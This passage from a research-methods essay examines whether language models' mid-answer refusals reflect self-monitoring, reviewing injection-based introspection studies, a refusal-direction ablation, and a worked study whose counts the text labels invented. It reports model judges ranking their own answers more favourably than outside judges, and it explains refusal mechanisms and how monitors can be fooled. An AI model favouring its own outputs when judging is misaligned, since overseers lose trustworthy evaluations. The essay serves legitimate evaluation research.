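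They found two groups of features. "Gate" features make the model answer "No" by default. "Evidence carrier" features become more active when someone injects a vector, and they suppress the gates, which allows the model to answer "Yes". Different concepts activate different evidence carriers, but these act on many of the same gates.

Interventions support this account. When the researchers returned the most important gates to their ordinary activity during an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. The model could still often name the injected concept if the researchers began its answer with "Yes", although its success rate fell from 57.7% to 46.2%. This resembles the pattern for component P, in which the model lost detection but kept most of the underlying information. Copying gate values from injected runs into ordinary ones made the model report an injection in up to 25.1% of cases.

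The mechanism also seems to be separate from refusal. Removing the refusal direction raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from zero to 7.3%, while the main gate feature responded to injections much as before. Refusal training had apparently made the model less likely to report injections but had not given it the ability to detect them. The researchers used weaker injections for this comparison because stronger ones made the modified model incoherent.

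The simpler explanation that injected vectors just push the model along a single direction towards saying "Yes" can't account for all of its reports of injection. In 23.3% of pairs of easily detected concepts, the model reported an injection both when the researchers added the difference between the two concepts' vectors and when they subtracted it.

The circuit gives the model privileged access, since nothing in the text reveals the injection. It is less clear whether the circuit contains a second-order representation. Singh and colleagues ask for three kinds of evidence, and the results provide some of the first kind, because the same gates respond to many different concepts. There is little sign that the model uses the signal for anything except answering the question. Many gate features are active before or within negative answers in general, so they may represent only "the answer is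 no" rather than anything about the model's own state. When the prompt didn't mention injections, the model detected fewer of them and gave more false alarms.

It is also unclear whether the circuit can distinguish an injection from other anomalies, because the same model reported injections more often when Singh and colleagues emphasized a concept in the prompt than when they injected one.

*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a task that leaves less room for such confusion. The researchers injected a vector at one of ten labelled positions in a fixed text, and the model had to name the position or answer "none". Three open models averaged 44% to 66% correct on injected trials, compared with 10% for guessing among the positions. The researchers had selected the concepts that worked best, so typical accuracy would be lower.

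One group of attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information between tokens, affected whether the model reported a position, and another affected which position it named. The researchers combined the first group's values from an injection at one position with the second group's values from an injection at another. The model then named the second group's position in about 38% to 40% of trials and the first group's in 3% to 5%. The model therefore has partly separate mechanisms for detecting a change and locating it. A mechanism that only signaled a change would need less structure, but a mechanism could also locate an unusual value without representing it as a fact about the model.

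Zou and colleagues argue that detecting an unusual internal state can count as introspection if the report depends on that state and isn't a direct translation of the injected vector into an answer. This is a reasonable standard for privileged access, but it is weaker than Singh and colleagues' standard for second-order representation.

A second-order representation in this task would not establish one in refusals either. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey suggests that models most likely have several narrow circuits for different introspective tasks, and says the experiments provide no evidence of a general monitor. Macar and colleagues call their own setting highly artificial. Researchers could test for a connection by holding the gates at their ordinary level while the library's model writes. If the model still makes well-placed stops, it doesn't need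 this circuit to stop itself.

These findings also mean that if the library's model stops after researchers add a spoiler direction, it may have detected the interference rather than the spoiler. Random directions are a poor control because Zou and colleagues' models located them at rates below chance. Researchers should instead add vectors for meaningful but irrelevant concepts, such as bread, at a strength that makes them as detectable as the spoiler direction. If the bread vector stops the summary as often as the spoiler direction does, the model is probably reacting to the interference.

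## Running the tests together and reading a mixed result

Interventions on hidden states take more work and need more controls than the other tests, so researchers should leave them until last. By then, the easier tests may already have explained the stops. The order, the predictions and the worked study below are proposals, and every count in the worked study is invented.

### Cheapest exclusions first

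A sensible order is:

1. Check the logs for external cut-offs.
2. Measure how well the prompt alone predicts the stops.
3. Compare responses to the same prompt, and measure how well word counts predict which of them stop.
4. Switch to an arbitrary rule and see whether the stops move with it.
5. Give the same text to a near-twin, and to the model itself under a visitor's name.
6. Train probes and follow the harm score up to the stop.
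7. Change the model's intention at an earlier point, by patching or steering, while keeping the text the same.

Steps 1 to 3 reuse existing text, steps 4 and 5 need new runs, and steps 6 and 7 need access to hidden states. Prompt-only prediction comes early because it may well succeed, as it did for Howard and colleagues on refusals in general.

A developer who only wants to know whether the library's model will still stop when a spoiler is worded in an unfamiliar way can finish after step 4. Testing a claim about self-monitoring requires the later steps too. If a near-twin predicts the stops as well as the model's own probabilities do, content reading is enough to explain the stops, and researchers can reasonably end the testing there unless they have many sentences whose endings are still open.

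The result of one test can mean that researchers need new prompts before they can run the next. If the model always stops on some prompts and never stops on the others, there will be no prompt for which they can compare a response where it stopped with one where it didn't.

### The predictions side by side

Each cell in the table gives the answer that an explanation predicts. A dagger means that at least one other explanation in the same column predicts the same answer. The word test compares responses to the same prompt. The tests that need new runs use the model without any outside filter.

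| Explanation | Prompt alone predicts the stops? | Words alone predict them? | Stops follow an arbitrary rule? | Same text stops the model under a visitor's name? | Near-twin predicts the stops as well? | Harm score rises first? | Changing an earlier intention changes the stops? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| External cut-off | Partly† | Depends on the filter | No† | No | Depends on the filter | Depends on the filter | No† |
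| Prompt-triggered refusal | Almost fully | No† | Only if the request gives it away | Yes† | Yes† | No† | No† |
| Surface-cue refusal | Partly† | Yes | No† | Yes† | Yes† | No† | No† |
| Content reading | Partly† | No† | Yes† | Yes† | Yes† | Yes† | No† |
| Self-specific monitoring | Partly† | No† | Yes† | Perhaps less often | No | Yes† | Yes |

Every cell for content reading has a dagger, so no single test can establish it. Researchers have to combine results, such as finding that stops follow an arbitrary rule but don't change with an earlier intention.

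Content reading and self-specific monitoring predict the same result on four of the seven tests. They predict different results when the text is put under the visitor's name, but that difference is unreliable because a model may simply apply its rule to its own speech. Any case for self-monitoring therefore depends mostly on the near-twin test and the test that changes the model's intention. The intention test is an advantage over the animal research, because self-monitoring predicts a distinct result there, whereas Hampton could infer introspection only by excluding the alternatives.

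The table also assumes that a model's refusals have a single cause. If a model sometimes reacts to a phrase and sometimes to the plot, the word classifier will partly succeed, and researchers should report how much of the refusal behavior it explains instead of forcing a yes or no.

### How many stops a study needs

Suppose researchers want to know whether the library's model stops on 70% of risky answers under its own name but only 60% under a visitor's. If the two conditions use different answers, the number needed in each is

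n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the false-positive rate at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. With p₁ = 0.6 and p₂ = 0.7, n is 7.84 × 0.45 / 0.01, or 353. A slightly more exact formula gives 356, so researchers should plan for about 355 cases per condition. If 4% of responses contain a stop, collecting 355 stops takes about 8,900 responses. Detecting a difference between 65% and 70% would take 1,372 cases per condition.

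A rate of 4% is realistic only if the model often comes close to breaking its rule. For example, McKenzie and colleagues saw no spontaneous restarts without steering.

The formula assumes that every case is independent. Evaluators often violate this assumption by counting several responses to one prompt as separate cases, which can make the standard error look much too small. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) examined a reading test with several questions about each passage. Accounting for the shared passages made the standard error about three times as large, so the effective sample size was about a ninth of the number of questions.

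If each prompt supplies m stops and the correlation between them is r, the required number of stops grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)r. With ten stops per prompt and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2.8, and the required number rises from 355 to 994. A large total can come from a modest number of prompts. *The Instability of Safety* (2025), a study of how consistently models refuse, collected 70,080 responses from 876 prompts.

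*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) explains that extra responses to the same prompts reduce sampling noise but not the variation between prompts. In Miller's example, where the prompts' true rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, going from one response per prompt to two cuts the variance of the estimate by a third, and no number of responses can cut it by more than two thirds. To reduce it further, researchers have to write new prompts. Lowering the temperature to reduce the noise changes the behaviour under study and can increase the variation between prompts.

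Pairing further reduces the number of prompts needed. Researchers can replay the same unfinished answer under both names and, with an open model, read the probability of the stop symbol directly. The bracketed term in the formula then becomes the variance of the difference between the two probabilities. Suppose the probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.3 under each name and a correlation of 0.8. The variance of the difference is 0.09 + 0.09 − 2 × 0.8 × 0.09 = 0.036, and n falls to about 28 independent prompts. That is too few to rely on, since one odd novel could dominate the result, but the reduction shows why *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) strongly recommends paired comparison. The software package in *evalci* (2026) handles grouped responses and calculates sample sizes.

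### A worked study with a mixed result

Researchers choose an open-weight model with public training data and confirm that the data contain no late refusals. They give the model the plot of an invented mystery novel and tell it to answer a visitor's question without revealing the culprit. If it is about to reveal the culprit, it must break off and print a hash sign. The researchers write 178 of these plots, each with one question, and sample 50 responses per question, for 8,900 in total. They use another 100 plots only to train classifiers and choose a layer.

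The researchers run no outside filter. Of 371 responses that break off partway, 15 hit the length limit. The other 356, or 4.0%, are mid-generation refusals.

Half of the questions ask about the last chapter, and these account for 312 of the 356 stops. The prompt clearly affects how often the model stops. But the model stops in only 7% of responses to those questions, so the prompt can't explain why one response stops and another continues.

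To study that, the researchers pair each stop with a response to the same question that continued past the same position. They cut both texts off just before that position and test how often different predictors pick the one that stopped. Guessing would be right on 178 of the 356 pairs on average. One predictor is the near-twin, which the developers trained on the same data from a different random start. The researchers give it the same plot, rule and texts, and use its own probability of printing the hash sign as its prediction.

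| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Word-count classifier picks the stop | 192 of 356 pairs (54%) |
| Model's own stop probability picks the stop | 320 of 356 pairs (90%) |
| Near-twin picks the stop | 313 of 356 pairs (88%) |
| Model stops again when replayed under its own name | 249 of 356 answers (70%) |
| Model stops on the same text under a visitor's name | 240 of 356 answers (67%) |

The researchers also take 100 unfinished answers that are heading towards the culprit and 100 that are heading towards the name of the ship's next port. Under the original rule, the model stops on 68 of the first group and 6 of the second. When the rule forbids naming the port instead, it stops on 8 of the first group and 64 of the second, so which answers it stops depends on the rule.

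At the layer chosen using the extra novels, a probe for spoilers starts to separate the stops from their pairs about six tokens before the stop. A probe on the near-twin's hidden states starts to separate them at the same point.

For the last test, the researchers find 60 unfinished sentences that could equally well name the culprit or clear a suspect. Earlier in the answer, they add a vector that steers the model towards naming the culprit, then remove it. With the rule off, this raises the number of sentences that name the culprit from 30 to 48, so the vector changes how the sentences continue. With the rule on, the model stops on 17 sentences with the culprit vector, 15 without steering and 16 with a vector for "bread". Compared with no steering, the culprit vector added stops on 7 sentences and removed them on 5.

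The word classifier's 54% has a 95% interval of roughly 49% to 59%, so vocabulary explains little. But the near-twin does almost as well as the model's own probabilities, so the weak vocabulary result doesn't show that the model was monitoring itself. The two disagree about 37 pairs, of which the model's probabilities get 22 right and the near-twin 15, an overall difference of 2 percentage points. Resampling whole novels gives a 90% interval of −1 to +5 points for that difference, well inside the 10-point margin that the researchers set in advance.

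Content reading is enough to explain these stops, while the prompt affects how often the model comes near a spoiler. The study offers no evidence of self-specific monitoring but doesn't rule it out, because the interval for the intention test runs from about −6 to +13 points. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports a comparable result from real models, in which a second model trained on the same data predicted the first model's behaviour as well as the first model did.

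Now suppose the near-twin had picked only 242 of the 356 stops (68%) and everything else had stayed the same. The gap could reflect privileged access, or the near-twin could be worse at following plots. The researchers could check by testing how well each model predicts both its own stops and the other's. The similar stop rates under both names would give some support to a difference in reading, but they wouldn't settle the question. The verdict would become undecided, and the next step would be to enlarge the intention test. Steering changed the outcome on 12 of 60 sentences, so detecting a 10-point effect would take about 160 independent sentences.

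A different intention result would change the verdict more. Suppose the culprit vector had raised the stops from 15 to 33 of 60, while the "bread" vector had raised them only to 16. The study would then support the weaker form of self-specific monitoring, in which the model has a private signal but doesn't need it for most of its stops. That would hold even if the near-twin still predicted 88% of ordinary stops.

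### Errors that can change the verdict

Suppose the researchers had tested the spoiler probe at all 28 layers and at each of the last 20 tokens, then reported the best result. That makes 560 comparisons, and about 28 would pass a 5% test even if the hidden states contained nothing relevant. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a brain-scanning experiment in which an analysis that didn't correct for multiple comparisons showed signs of social emotion in a dead fish. The paper reproduces the problem in a language model with random weights, where an uncorrected search across layers turned up apparent links to whether film reviews were positive or negative.

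Choosing the layer on separate material prevents this, provided that the two sets don't overlap. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) studied whether models that give in to a majority still represent the fact behind their original answer, and they let no key entity appear in both of their sets of facts. Researchers can also repeat the whole search with shuffled labels. Twenty shuffles are enough for a basic check, because if the result with the real labels beats all of them, its p-value is 1/21, just under 5%.

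If the model being tested also judges its own answers, the share of violations it catches can look too high. Suppose 100 answers would break the rule, and the model stops before 60 of them. If it then judges the other 40, it may overlook 30 violations for the same reason it failed to stop. It would then seem to have caught 60 of 70 violations, or 86%, when the true figure is 60%.

Hiding which model wrote an answer doesn't solve this. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every model ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges did, and hiding authorship removed only about 8% of the bias. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) cautions that a model may prefer its own answers because they are better. But it also notes that models tend to judge a task well when they perform it well, so a subject's blind spots would carry over to its judgements.

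The judge should therefore come from another model family, and people should check a sample of its labels. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, did both, except that the judge, Llama-3.3-70B, came from the same family as one of the two models tested. When the judge rescored the same 600 replies, it gave the same label 98.5% of the time, and most of the noise came from the tested models' randomness. A study with a similarly consistent judge would gain more from extra questions than from a better judge.

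Researchers can easily mistake a null result for proof that there is no effect, as happens in animal research. Farrar, Vernouillet and colleagues (2023), in *Reporting and interpreting non-significant results in animal cognition research*, found 44 article titles that made claims based on non-significant results, and 37 of them stated that there was no effect. In the worked study, the equivalent mistake would be to write that earlier intentions don't affect stopping, when the data are consistent with an effect of 13 points.

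Kaplan's results show that a null result can mislead. After training on medical advice that was 75% harmful, a reasoning model gave about as many well-behaved answers as a version trained only on good advice. With its reasoning switched off, the same model gave 30 percentage points fewer. Researchers who find no sign of monitoring in one setting should therefore say which setting they tested.

Researchers also need to show that the test could have detected an effect if there was one. Ni and Zou first tried to read a model's preferred answer while it followed an instruction to give a different one. Their method ranked the preferred answer first in none of 1,000 cases, although they knew that the two answers differed. Without that check, they could have mistaken a failed readout for a change in the model's preferred answer. Kaplan guards against the opposite error by comparing two samples from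 an unchanged model to measure how much they differ by chance.

When a working test finds no effect, researchers should report how large an effect the results cannot rule out. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) does this for models that failed to report injected pain states. It gives upper bounds of 2.5% to 3.9% on how often the models could have identified the state beyond what the text revealed. Farrar and colleagues recommend equivalence tests, which check whether an effect is smaller than a margin chosen for its practical importance, or Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data.

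### What to fix in advance and what to publish

Before looking at the test data, researchers should write down:

- what counts as a stop, and which responses they will exclude
- the prompts, sampling settings and number of novels
- which model serves as the near-twin, and how close its predictions must be to count as equally good
- the layer and token positions, or the rule for choosing them
- the verdict that each pattern of results would support.

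Registering such a plan protects less against selective reporting here than in animal research, because anyone can run a language model many times before registering. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose running the final analysis on the first suitable model released after registration. They tested this on two tasks where they knew there was no effect. In about 73% of cases, a choice of prompt and settings that produced a false effect on one model did not produce one on the next.

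Replicating the result on a new model works well for a claim about language models in general, but less well for a claim about why one particular model stops. The new model may stop for a different reason, so a failure to replicate wouldn't refute the original finding. Researchers could instead register the plan, then write new novels and test the same model on those. If they trained the model on the rule themselves, they could also repeat the training from another random start.

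Plans sometimes need to change. For one model, Ni and Zou's rule for choosing layers selected only a layer where they could not compare two readout methods as planned. They wrote a new rule before running the test data, kept the old one on file and recorded the change. They also published their failed check and their negative results.

A study of late stops should publish every response, including those that continued, along with the token probabilities and the counts for each novel. Readers can't use percentages alone to recalculate the intervals with whole novels as the unit. If the rule is harmless, researchers can also release the full text, so that others can try a stronger word classifier or a closer near-twin on the same stops.
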